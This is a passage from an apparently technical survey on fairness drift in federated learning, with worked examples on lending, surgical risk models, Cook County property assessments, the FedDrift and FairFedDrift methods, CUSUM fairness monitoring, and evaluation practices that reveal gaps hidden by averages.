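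Their lending example, a rise in applications from communities that banks used to underserve, fits the definition less well. More applications alone change the group proportions. They involve group-specific drift only if the repayment rate also changes for people in those communities with the same recorded features.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of drift. Suppose group b makes up 10% of the population and the model is 90% accurate for both groups. If its accuracy for group b falls to 60%, overall accuracy becomes

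0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

A gap of 30 points has opened, but total accuracy has fallen by only three. If accuracy for group a had risen by 3.3 points in the same period, total accuracy would not have fallen at all.

In a federation, drift affects the total even less while it is limited to a small client. Suppose the three banks together have 100,000 applicants a year, and group b again makes up 10% of applicants at the large bank, 20% at the middle bank and 40% at the small bank. Accuracy for group b falls from 90% to 60% at the small bank in year 1, at the middle bank in year 2 and at the large bank in year 3.

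| | Banks with a 30-point gap | Gap over all banks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 0 | 90.0% |
| Year 1 | Small | 2.1 points | 89.8% |
| Year 2 | Small and middle | 6.3 points | 89.3% |
| Year 3 | All three | 30 points | 86.6% |

In year 1, the small bank's accuracy falls by 12 points, but accuracy over all banks falls by only 0.24 points. The global gap between groups also stays small until the drift reaches the large bank, which has most of group b's applicants.

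Salazar and colleagues observed the same masking with federated averaging on images of handwritten digits. They inverted the colours of some images to create a second group, then swapped the labels of two digits in that group only. When the second group was a tenth the size of the first, its loss varied widely over time while the overall loss stayed fairly stable. When it was half the size of the first group, both losses visibly changed. Their algorithm, FairFedDrift, therefore tracks each group's loss separately.

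### Ten years of surgical predictions

The best long-run evidence on changing disparities comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,739,666 surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by sex and for Black and White patients.

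The models already had gaps on the 2013 test cases, shown here in percentage points:

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black minus White patients | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| True positive rate, women minus men | +8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |

The gaps of −0.5 and +8.6 were not statistically significant. The models for readmission and pneumonia were more accurate overall for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of the women who had the complication. Complications were rarer among women, so accuracy for women depended more on correct predictions of "no complication".

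Davis and colleagues compared the original models with versions they updated whenever calibration over the whole population got worse. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. The article reports the direction of the later changes and trend tests in its text, but shows the sizes of the changes only in graphs.

| Gap | Model | Change without updates | Effect of updates |
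|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race | Pneumonia | Widened | Accuracy rose in both groups, but the gap remained |
| Accuracy by sex | Readmission | Widened | Gap returned to about its initial size |
| Accuracy by sex | Death | Widened | Gap widened less |
| Accuracy by sex | Pneumonia | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Calibration by sex | Pneumonia | Narrowed | Gap was larger in later years than without updates |

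The pneumonia model started out 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, but its accuracy then fell faster for Black patients. The accuracy gap must therefore have closed before it widened in the other direction, so a chart of its absolute size would have shown an improvement at first.

The accuracy gaps between the sexes widened in women's favour, but in the pneumonia model the calibration gap narrowed. Calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so fairness improved by the study's measure even though women did not benefit. Updating the model then improved calibration mostly for men, which widened the gap again. These updates harmed fairness only in the sense of equality between the sexes. A hospital that cared about the accuracy of each patient's risk estimate would still prefer the updated model.

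Davis and colleagues suggest that men benefited more because they accounted for 91% of cases. A correction that improves calibration averaged over everyone will mainly fit the majority.

The readmission model lost more accuracy and calibration than the other two, but its gaps between Black and White patients stayed stable.

These results are exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. The quarterly groups also contained few cases of rare outcomes. The study had about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, and about 1% of all patients died, so the death model's true positive rate for women in each quarter is calculated from fewer than 40 deaths.

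### Property values in a moving market

A fixed home valuation can become unfair because prices rise faster in some places than in others. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied this in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor's estimate of a home's value determines its property tax. The estimates normally stay fixed for three years. The study's groups are cheaper and more expensive homes, and neighbourhoods with larger and smaller shares of Black and Hispanic residents.

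Suppose an assessor correctly values one home at $100,000 and another at $400,000. Over the next three years, the cheaper home's price rises by 10% and the other's by 50%. The assessments are now 91% and 67% of the market prices, so the owner of the cheaper home pays 36% more tax per dollar of value. In general, with assessments A fixed and market prices P moving,

change in [log(A/P) for cheap homes − log(A/P) for expensive homes] = price growth of expensive homes − price growth of cheap homes,

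with growth measured in logarithms. The direction of the drift therefore depends only on which prices grow faster.

Liu's main measure is the price slope, which relates the log of the assessment ratio (A/P) to the log of the sale price among homes in the same township. A slope of −0.43 means a home selling for 10% more has an assessment ratio about 4% lower, so owners of cheaper homes pay more tax relative to their homes' value.

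The county replaced its old regressions and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and richer data, first in Chicago in 2021, then in the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared the change in each region's price slope with the change over the same quarters in regions the county was not reassessing. The Chicago analysis used 176,567 sales.

| | Chicago, 2021 | North, 2022 | South, 2023 |
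|---|---|---|---|
| Price slope before | −0.43 | about −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Estimated effect on the slope | +0.216 | +0.042 | +0.007 |
| Average error before and after | 40.0% → 28.0% | 17.1% → 15.9% | 26.7% → 26.7% |

The new system removed about half of Chicago's disparity. If the whole change goes to the cheaper home, that means about $660 less tax a year for a $200,000 home compared with one worth $543,000. The estimates for the two suburban regions were too small to distinguish from zero. The North already had fairly accurate assessments, so there was less to correct.

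In the South, drift made assessments fairer by offsetting part of an existing bias. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods but rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The 2017 assessments stayed fixed, so the price slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the next reassessment in 2020. Liu cites Detroit as an opposite case, where assessments became sharply more unfair to owners of cheap homes as prices fell faster than assessments.

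The new model then came into use in the South just as annual price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods dropped from 19% in 2022 to 4% in 2023. The model had been trained on data from the years of rapid growth, and its values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest. In Chicago, prices in the cheap neighbourhoods kept rising after the reassessment, so the new values there were soon too low, which helped the owners of cheap homes. Part of the difference between the two regions therefore came from price changes after the model's training data ended.

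The Chicago result is convincing because the slope changed abruptly in the quarter of the reassessment and the change persisted for two years. But only three regions took part, and the statistical test that accounts for so few regions gives a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether the analysis adjusts for neighbourhood composition. The evidence on race is weaker. Among homes of equal price, assessments became less dependent on a neighbourhood's share of Black and Hispanic residents, but with a p-value of 0.12. A slope of zero is also an unrealistic target, because a buyer who overpays makes a correct assessment look too low.

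New York City requires a bias audit of hiring algorithms every year. Liu argues that audits should instead take place when prices in different market segments diverge, but has not tested whether this would work better than a fixed schedule.

Under the strict definition, group-specific drift leaves one group untouched. Neither the surgical models nor the property assessments fit this definition, because accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, and prices rose in both cheap and expensive neighbourhoods. Disparities changed because the groups changed at different rates, so anyone searching only for drift that meets the strict definition would miss both cases.

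### What carries over to a federation

Neither study is federated. Davis and colleagues used a national database that combines records from all the veterans' hospitals, and one county office valued every home in Liu's study. The two studies therefore provide no evidence on how averaging models across clients affects drift.

The definitions apply directly to data that arrive over time, because the same mathematics covers differences between clients and between dates. *FedDAA* (2025) also treats the two together. Three banks observed for four quarters have 12 local gaps, one for each bank in each quarter. Even if all 12 are zero, the gap over all banks and the whole year can be large, as in the college example.

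The property study also suggests a risk for shared models, because Cook County's regions resemble clients that receive a new model while their local markets are at different stages. If a federation sends every bank the same update on the same day, the update could narrow the gap at a bank where an old trend continues and widen it at one where the trend has just reversed.

Federated averaging counts every record equally, so an update that aims only to restore average performance may mainly help the majority, as recalibration mainly helped men in the surgical study. This is a reasonable expectation, but Davis and colleagues did not test it, because they adjusted the scores of existing models and did not retrain them across clients.

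Clients can also join and leave a federation, a source of change that did not arise in either study. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) lists this alongside drift in each client's data. If department B left the college example, the overall gap would fall from 48 points to zero without any change in how either department treats applicants. Comparing the two dates using only the clients present at both would remove this effect.

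## Can a federated system detect and correct drift that affects one group?

A federated system can detect drift in one group if each client tracks that group's loss separately and learns people's true outcomes soon enough. Researchers have shown this only with simulated drift. Banks and hospitals often wait months or years for outcomes, and some changes can't be detected until then.

A single shared model works badly when drift reaches clients at different times, even if groups play no part. If repayment behaviour has changed at the small bank but not at the other two, no one model fits all three. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues therefore proposed FedDrift, which keeps several shared models, in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2022). In each period, a client measures every model's loss on its new data and adopts the model with the lowest loss. If that loss exceeds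 the previous period's lowest loss by more than a threshold δ, the client starts a new model of its own. The server later merges two models if each does nearly as well on the other's data as on its own.

One test of FedDrift used satellite images from 2002 to 2017, with five world regions as clients. The types of building in the African images changed sharply in 2014, while the worldwide mix changed slowly. After that, a model trained on all regions was 48% accurate for Africa and 66% elsewhere. In 2014, FedDrift moved Africa to a model it had already created for Oceania. Averaged over regions and years, FedDrift reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative.

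### FairFedDrift step by step

FairFedDrift, the method of Salazar and colleagues, adapts FedDrift by replacing a client's total loss with a separate loss for each group. Each period has five steps:

1. Each client calculates every shared model's loss on its new data, separately for each group.
2. A model passes if no group's loss is more than δₛ higher than the same model's loss for that group on the previous period's data. Each group s can have its own threshold.
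3. The client follows the passing model with the lowest sum of group losses. If no model passes, it opens a new one.
4. The server compares the models in pairs. If using either model on the other's data raises no group's loss by more than its threshold, the two probably fit the same concept, and the server averages them into one.
5. Clients train each model on the data from the periods in which they followed it, and the server averages the results as usual.

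Suppose group b makes up 10% of a bank's applicants, and the relation between features and repayment changes for that group alone. Another bank has already gone through the same change and created a new model.

| | Loss, group a | Loss, group b | Total loss | Sum of group losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before the drift | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.55 |
| Old model, after the drift | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.315 | 1.15 |
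| New model, after the drift | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.328 | 0.72 |

Group b's loss triples, but total loss rises by only 0.06. With a threshold of 0.10, FedDrift would not detect the change, and the bank would keep the old model, which still has the lower total loss. A threshold of 0.05 would detect it, but Salazar and colleagues warn that low thresholds can produce too many models. FairFedDrift rejects the old model because of the jump in group b's loss. Even without that test, it would select the new model, since the sum weights both groups equally.

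Salazar and colleagues saw FedDrift and FairFedDrift behave this way on images of digits. Both methods detected the drift in the third period. In the fourth, some drifted clients went back to the original model under FedDrift but used the models created for the new concept under FairFedDrift.

### What the experiments found

Salazar and colleagues ran their experiments with ten clients over ten periods. They used the digit images with inverted colours and swapped labels, images of clothing altered in the same way, and the census dataset Adult. In Adult, they changed the outcomes of some non-White people, for example by recording all non-White men as high earners. They tested each client's model on the next period's data.

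The table shows the results when the smaller group was a tenth the size of the larger one. Each fairness measure is the lower of the two groups' values divided by the higher, so 1 means parity. "Oracle" is an idealised method that is always given the concept each client's data follow.

| Data | Measure | FedAvg | FedDrift | FairFedDrift | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
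| | Ratio of group accuracies | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Clothing | Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | Ratio of group accuracies | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Adult | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| | Ratio of group accuracies | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | Equality of opportunity | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| | Predictive parity | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On the digits, overall accuracy shows almost none of the difference between the methods. If the smaller group is the one with lower accuracy, the averages imply that its accuracy was about 81% with one-model federated averaging (FedAvg), 83% with FedDrift and 87% with FairFedDrift, while the larger group's accuracy fell from about 96% to 95%. The fall is probably because opening a new model for one group's drift also divides the other group's records between models, although nothing has changed for that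 group.

FairFedDrift's advantage over FedDrift on the digits is about as large as the standard deviations, which are 0.04 for FairFedDrift and 0.06 for FedDrift. This advantage shrank when the smaller group was one-twentieth the size of the larger one, with ratios of 0.84 for FedDrift, 0.87 for FairFedDrift and 0.90 for the oracle.

FedDrift did better than FairFedDrift on equality of opportunity in the Adult dataset, but it also did better than the oracle, so poor drift detection can't explain FairFedDrift's worse result. The standard deviations are about 0.15, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The artificial labels may also matter. Once every non-White man is labelled a high earner, a model that learns this rule can recognise high earners more easily among non-White people than among White people. The equality of opportunity ratio then moves away from 1 because the model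 has adapted correctly.

FairFedDrift gives a group a model that fits its current data, but it has no fairness constraint, so it does not correct any gap that remains in that model. The oracle's ratio of 0.93 on the digits is therefore close to the best this approach can achieve. Salazar and colleagues state that existing fair federated methods did about as well as federated averaging under this kind of drift, but they don't report the figures. Combining those methods with FairFedDrift would be a natural way to address the remaining gap, but they did not do this.

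### Costs and weak points

The server sends every shared model to every client and compares the models in pairs, so communication and computation grow with the number of models. Limiting FedDrift to one new shared model per period lowered its accuracy by about one point in a test with digits. Clients also have to store past data and remember which model they followed in each period. This burden may be small, because Salazar and colleagues found that keeping only recent periods made little difference to accuracy or fairness on the digits.

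Privacy is a harder problem because a model that one client has trained alone is sent to all the others, a risk that Jothimurugesan and colleagues acknowledge. With FairFedDrift, the new model may exist because of a change in a small group at a small bank. Clients also need to know each person's group membership, which many lenders do not record.

Someone must also choose the thresholds. FedDrift's accuracy was fairly insensitive to this choice, since using one fixed threshold for all the datasets lowered it by at most about a point. Salazar and colleagues tried eight values for FairFedDrift, from 0.05 to 1.5, and left automatic selection to future work.

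Under the published passing rule, a model can pass even if its loss for one group is high. Suppose the bank's old model fails because group b's loss jumps from 0.30 to 0.90, and the only other model has a loss of 0.85 for group b both before and after the drift. The second model passes because its loss has not risen, so the bank must use it and the system does not create a new one. FedDrift avoids this by comparing the lowest loss now with the lowest loss before, and FairFedDrift could do the same for each group.

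A rise in loss also does not prove concept drift, because covariate shift can cause it too. *FedDAA* criticises earlier multi-model methods for failing to distinguish the two and so discarding old data that would still be useful. It summarises each client's data by the model's average output for each true outcome, and reports drift only if this summary moves to a different cluster. But the summary averages over everyone with the same outcome, so it could hide a change in a small group.

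Few studies appear to combine change over time, demographic groups and federation, and the experiments with FairFedDrift remain the main evidence. More recent papers tend to cover two of the three. *FedDAA* addresses drift in a federation but not demographic groups. *FedPF* (2025) combines group fairness and privacy in a federation and bounds how much global fairness can worsen when group distributions "drift across clients", which refers to differences between clients rather than change over time. The 2026 studies of fairness monitoring follow groups over time, but in data held in one place.

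### Learners that adjust after every decision

Outside federated learning, methods for data streams handle fairness and drift together. FABBOO (Iosifidis et al., 2021) combines 20 decision trees that replace branches that stop predicting well. It also keeps a running count of each group's approvals from the start of the stream. When the gap between groups exceeds a set tolerance, it changes the approval threshold for the disadvantaged group.

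For demographic parity, it first calculates how many more approvals would close the cumulative gap:

n = (applicants from b) × (approval rate of a) − (approvals in b).

If each group has had 1,000 applicants, and the model has approved 600 from group a and 550 from group b, group b is 50 approvals short of parity. FABBOO takes the recent members of group b that it wrongly refused, ranks them by score and moves the group's threshold to the 50th score. On the Adult dataset, its cumulative gap was 0.002, compared with 0.178 for a similar learner without the fairness and imbalance corrections. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for positive and negative cases, was 76.3%, compared with 73.9%.

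FABBOO also gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer, to help the model detect it. In the experiments on New York police records, an earlier fairness-aware tree had a demographic parity gap of less than 0.1 points because it made almost no positive predictions, and it recognised only 0.4% of the felonies.

Salazar and colleagues give several reasons why such learners do not transfer directly to a federation. The learners need direct access to group membership, process one record at a time, and rely on decision trees, which may reveal private data when clients share them. Researchers have also tested them mainly on drift that affects both groups. The need for group membership is the least convincing objection, because FairFedDrift's clients need it too. The counts behind FABBOO's formula would be easy to add up across banks. Trees are the greater obstacle, because a server cannot average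 two trees with different branches the way it averages two lists of parameters.

In a federated system, too, moving a threshold would correct only part of the damage from drift. If drift has changed which applicants in group b are likely to repay, lowering the threshold approves more of them, but the model still ranks them in the wrong order.

### Adding up small excesses

FedDrift and FairFedDrift compare consecutive periods, so they can miss slow drift. With a threshold of 0.25, a group's loss could rise by 0.10 in every period and never trigger a response, although it would be 1.0 higher after ten periods. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to slow changes. It adds up how far a gap exceeds its acceptable level:

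Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ − κ).

Here Sₜ is the gap in period t, μ is the acceptable or usual gap, and κ is a small allowance for chance. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds the limit h. Suppose a bank accepts a gap of 10 points and sets an allowance of 1 point and an alarm limit of 10.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 8 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
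| Gap minus 11 | −3 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

The small excess in quarter 2 disappears from the sum in quarter 3. The lasting excess that starts in quarter 4 builds up and triggers an alarm in quarter 6. With h = 5, the alarm would come one quarter earlier, but short random excesses would also trigger false alarms more often.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) measured this trade-off on synthetic patients in *KAISEN*. They monitored the equalized odds gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance, in windows of 1,200 patients. After 20 windows, they made the model miss more and more cases in the Medicaid and uninsured group. They set h as a multiple of the gap's standard deviation over eight initial windows. They ran 48 tests, using three randomly generated cohorts for each of 16 diseases.

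| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay (windows) | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

The average delay covers only the shifts the monitor detected, so it understates the drawbacks of a high limit. At the middle setting, the average delay is about 3,000 patients.

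The errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. At the middle setting, one random seed produced all 27 false alarms and another produced seven of the eight missed shifts. Most of the missed shifts were in the cohorts with the noisiest gaps before the shift, for which the rule set the highest alarm limits. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population may not work on another.

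This is a reason for a federation to calibrate the monitor at each client instead of sending every bank the same limit. Adding monitors also makes false alarms more frequent. If each of three banks checks one gap every quarter and has a false alarm every 21 quarters on average, the federation will have one about every seven quarters. Checking several measures for several groups would make false alarms routine.

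The second 2026 study, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), monitored the demographic parity gap using the same three settings as the bank in the example. Narla adjusted the decision thresholds of 21 models in eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and education, and then simulated a partial return of each model's original gap. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of deployment because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into the simulated shift and never flagged the other seven. One of those seven reached a gap of almost 13 points, but not for long enough to trigger an alarm. Because Narla set the size of every shift, the results show how the monitor performed, not how often fairness deteriorates in practice.

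Another kind of monitor reports a range for the gap after each decision. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish ranges that are reliable at any single moment from wider ones that are reliable at all moments together. A bank that checks a 95% range every day for years needs the wider kind, because the chance that at least one single-moment range will be wrong is much more than 5%. The paper's guarantees assume that the system does not change, so these monitors are better for checking whether a stable model is fair than for detecting when a model stopped being fair.

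### What to do after an alarm

Detecting drift does not show which correction will work. Roy and colleagues compared two corrections that leave the model unchanged. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Recalibrating each group's scores reduced the gap in only 19 runs, although calibration improved in 33. A hospital that checked only calibration would have counted many of those runs as successes even though the groups' error rates had grown further apart.

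*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports a better result for recalibration on centrally held data. The racial gaps in its credit model varied most in 2020 and 2021, during a simulated recession. Recalibrating by group lowered the average demographic parity gap by 2.6 points without making the model worse at ranking borrowers. The two results are compatible because they concern different fairness measures.

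Correcting a gap that is already small can be harmful. In Narla's tests, thresholds meant to produce demographic parity widened the gap in three of the four cases where it had started below 5 points. In one lending dataset, they brought low-income and high-income borrowers close to parity by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, when only 20% defaulted. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from a change in the objective used to set the thresholds. Even so, a monitor that reported only the ratio between the groups would have shown a success.

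A bank in a federation can change its own thresholds immediately, without the other banks. Training a new shared model takes longer, but it is the better remedy if the current model now ranks a group's applicants wrongly.

### When outcomes arrive late

FedDrift, FairFedDrift and FABBOO all need true outcomes, and in their experiments these are available immediately or by the next period. If the CUSUM example tracked gaps in predictive parity for two-year loans, the bank could not complete the figures for quarter 6 until quarter 14. By then, it would have been lending with a faulty model for more than two years.

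Some outcomes also become known before others. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) built monitors that match each prediction with later events, allowing for the delay, and tested them on COMPAS predictions of reoffending. If reoffending means a new offence within two years, the court knows that someone has reoffended as soon as it happens, but must wait until the two years are over to know that someone has not. A monitor can therefore start estimating true positive rates early, but can estimate false positive rates only after two years. The early estimates may be misleading if people who reoffend quickly differ from those who reoffend later.

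In lending, a default can happen early in a loan, but full repayment is known only at the end. A bank that counted only loans with a known outcome would therefore greatly overestimate the default rate among recent borrowers, so it should compare loans of the same age. It also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the group losses that FairFedDrift needs would cover only approved borrowers and would not show drift among refused applicants.

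Some clients may learn outcomes sooner than others. If the small bank makes one-year loans and the large bank makes five-year loans, the small bank's results could give the federation an early warning of drift. The large bank would still need evidence that the same change was happening among its own customers.

Other quantities are available immediately, including approval rates, scores and applicants' features. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) monitored moderation decisions in the Google Play Store during December 2025 without data on whether any decision was right. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. Such monitoring can quickly reveal unequal treatment, but it can't show which treatment was more accurate.

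If drift changes only P(Y ∣ X, G) for one group, no monitor can detect it without outcomes, because every statistic that a bank could calculate from groups, features and a fixed model's decisions has the same distribution as before. The correction by Asiaee and Aryan, which estimates new base rates from people whose outcomes are unknown, does not solve this problem because it assumes that P(X ∣ Y, G) stays fixed.

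Real drift often changes features too, so a shift in one group's incomes or scores is a good reason to look more closely. A bank can also shorten the wait for default data by tracking early signs of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months. This requires that a missed payment predict default equally well in both groups, which the bank can confirm only on older loans.

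## Which evaluation practices reveal disparities that averages hide?

An evaluation can reveal disparities if it calculates results separately for each client, group and period before summarising them. Otherwise, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out unnoticed.

Suppose three banks of equal size, North, East and West, share a model. Every quarter, each bank has 100 applicants from group a and 100 from group b who would repay. The table shows how many of these applicants the model approves, followed by the equal opportunity gap in percentage points.

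| | North | East | West | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | a 80, b 60 (+20) | a 60, b 80 (−20) | a 70, b 70 (0) | 70% and 70% (0) |
| Quarter 2 | a 80, b 60 (+20) | a 60, b 80 (−20) | a 40, b 40 (0) | 60% and 60% (0) |
| Quarter 3 | a 60, b 80 (−20) | a 80, b 60 (+20) | a 70, b 70 (0) | 70% and 70% (0) |

In quarter 1, the mean of the three signed gaps is zero, the mean of their absolute values is 13 points, and the largest is 20. Each of these values could also arise in a very different situation.

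| Summary of the gaps in quarter 1 | Value | Another situation with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of signed gaps | 0 | No gap at any bank |
| Mean of absolute gaps | 13 | A gap of 40 at one bank and none at the others |
| Largest absolute gap | 20 | A gap of +20 at every bank |
| Standard deviation of signed gaps | 16 | Gaps of 0, +20 and +40 |
| Gap in the pooled counts | 0 | No gap at any bank |

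The signed mean shows which group the banks favour on average, but opposite gaps cancel out. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation but removes the direction. The largest gap doesn't show how many banks come close to it. The standard deviation measures how much the gaps differ between banks, so it would be zero if every bank favoured group a by 20 points.

The pooled gap equals the signed mean here only because each bank has the same number of repayers from each group. In the college example, the local gaps averaged zero, but the pooled gap was 48 points.

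All five values are the same in all three quarters, although the banks' treatment of applicants changed twice. In quarter 2, West started refusing 60% of creditworthy applicants from both groups. Its gap stayed at zero, so no summary of gaps could reflect the change. In quarter 3, North and East each switched which group they favoured.

The measured disparity also depends on whether an auditor combines the quarters before or after calculating the gaps. If the auditor first adds up each bank's counts over the three quarters, North has approved 220 of 300 repayers from group a and 200 of 300 from group b, a gap of 6.7 points, and East has the same gap in the other direction. The largest gap is then 6.7 points, even though each bank had a gap of 20 points in every quarter. Taking the largest gap in each quarter and then averaging gives 20 points.

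### A report built from counts

All of these figures come from the four counts per group that a server can use to compute the global gap (applicants, repayers, approvals and approved repayers). Each bank reports the counts separately for each period, which makes 72 numbers for three banks, two groups and three quarters. The same counts also give each group's error rates.

A report based on these counts could have the following parts:

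| Part of the report | What it can reveal | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gap, from summed counts | A group that fares worse across the federation, including through its uneven spread over clients | 0 in every quarter |
| All local gaps, with their signs | Opposite gaps that cancel out | +20, −20 and 0 |
| Client with the largest gap | Where the groups' treatment differs most | North and East, 20 points |
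| Worst combination of client and group | The people whom the model serves worst | Both groups at West in quarter 2, 40% approved |
| Timeline for each client | Reversals and temporary gaps | North and East switch in quarter 3 |
| Error rates for each group | Harm to everyone alike | West falls from 70% to 40% |
| Models trained alone and on pooled data | Whether joining the federation helped | Requires extra training |

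North and East have the largest gaps, but in quarter 2 the worst-served applicants are at West. Reporting only the client with the largest gap would miss them.

A federation with thousands of phones could publish the share of clients whose local gap exceeds a limit in each direction, along with a few percentiles, since a list of every gap would be too long to read. The largest gap becomes less useful as the number of clients grows, because chance alone will produce a large gap somewhere.

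In their survey, Salazar and colleagues describe two ways to get the figures. Clients can evaluate the model on their own data and send aggregated statistics, or they can contribute records to a validation set at the server. The first way works for every part of the report if clients send counts, but if they send only their gaps, the server cannot recover the pooled gap. A shared validation set gives a pooled gap directly, but it reveals local gaps only if the server knows which client each record came from and has enough records from each. It also requires clients to share some of the data that federated learning was meant to keep with them.

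The survey also recommends measuring fairness at several stages of training, since a gap can change from round to round. The declearn software library, published by France's national computing research institute, Inria, has a "monitor-only" mode that measures fairness at each client and overall throughout training, without changing how the model learns. These measurements cover rounds of training on the same data, so detecting drift still requires separate measurements over months or quarters.

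Evaluations should report error rates alongside fairness gaps because a method can close a gap by making the model nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on the court dataset COMPAS, including FCFL, a 2021 method that limits the gap at each client. FCFL reduced the pooled demographic parity gap to 0.065, from 0.277 with federated averaging, and the largest local gap to 0.061, from 0.359. But accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.5%, and always predicting the more common outcome would be right for roughly 54% of defendants. Overall accuracy is enough to reveal a drop this large, but each group's error rates are needed to show who bears the extra mistakes.

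Comparing the federated model with one trained only on a client's own data shows whether joining the federation hurt that client, and comparing it with a model trained on the pooled data helps identify why. Suppose West, training alone, could have approved 75% of repayers in both groups in quarter 2. Joining the federation then lowered its approval rate for repayers by 35 percentage points, to 40%. If the pooled model would also have approved 40%, the loss comes from sharing one model with North and East, and a better averaging method would not remove it. If the pooled model would have approved 75%, the federated training procedure is the likelier cause.

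### More than one attribute and more than two groups

Averaging over people can hide disparities, just as averaging over banks can. Suppose a model approves 80% of men and 60% of women in racial group a, and 60% of men and 80% of women in racial group b, and all four subgroups are the same size. The approval rate is then 70% for each racial group and each sex. Separate audits by race and by sex would find no gap, although the approval rate for women in group a is 20 percentage points lower than for women in group b or men in group a.

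Federated research has rarely looked at combinations of attributes, such as race and gender. Of the 48 works on group fairness in Salazar and colleagues' survey, which runs to March 2025, only three dealt with more than one attribute and only nine with an attribute that had more than two values. None addressed intersections of attributes. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a model could learn about an underrepresented subgroup, such as Black women, from groups that share some of its characteristics, such as Black men. That might help in training, but an audit still has to measure the subgroup itself, because the audit is partly testing what the subgroup shares with those groups.

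In *FeDa4Fair*, Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025) present a software library that measures combinations of attributes at each client. They warn of an "illusion of fairness", in which a model looks fair on the server but discriminates at individual clients. Their experiments used US census data, with the fifty states and Puerto Rico as clients. Every client had a demographic parity gap above 0.09 by sex or by race. The larger gap was between the sexes in 22 clients and between white and other people in 29.

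One study compared each client's own model with three federated ones: ordinary federated averaging, local reweighting, and PUFFLE, which adds a fairness penalty to each client's training. Local reweighting and PUFFLE both aimed to reduce the gap between the sexes.

- Federated averaging increased both gaps at most clients.
- Reweighting and PUFFLE reduced the gap between the sexes at every client.
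- With either method, most clients had a larger racial gap than with their own model, although it was smaller than with ordinary federated averaging.

If the evaluation had measured disparities only by sex, both fairness methods would have appeared successful everywhere. But for the 29 clients whose largest disparity was by race, joining the federation usually increased that disparity. The clients' own models used XGBoost, which combines decision trees, so some of the difference could come from the type of model. However, the trend was the same when the clients trained simple logistic regressions instead.

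In another experiment, Heilmann and colleagues treated five racial groups separately and recorded which one had the largest gap at each client. After federated training, the group labelled "Others" had the largest gap more often, and PUFFLE and reweighting strengthened this shift. The largest racial gap shrank slightly, so reporting only its size would have hidden the change in which group had it. Both methods targeted sex, so this result does not show how a method targeting race would have performed.

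With more than two groups, the size of a gap also depends on which rates are compared. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a group with an 80% approval rate, a quarter to a group with a 60% rate and a quarter to a group with a 40% rate.

| Comparison | Largest gap | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Between any two groups | 40 points | Chang and Shokri |
| Between one group and everyone else | 33 points | Heilmann and colleagues |
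| Between one group and the whole population | 25 points | Zhang and colleagues |

One paper could report 25 points here and another 40 for the same decisions. Publishing each group's rate avoids this problem because readers can make whichever comparison they need.

### What recent papers report

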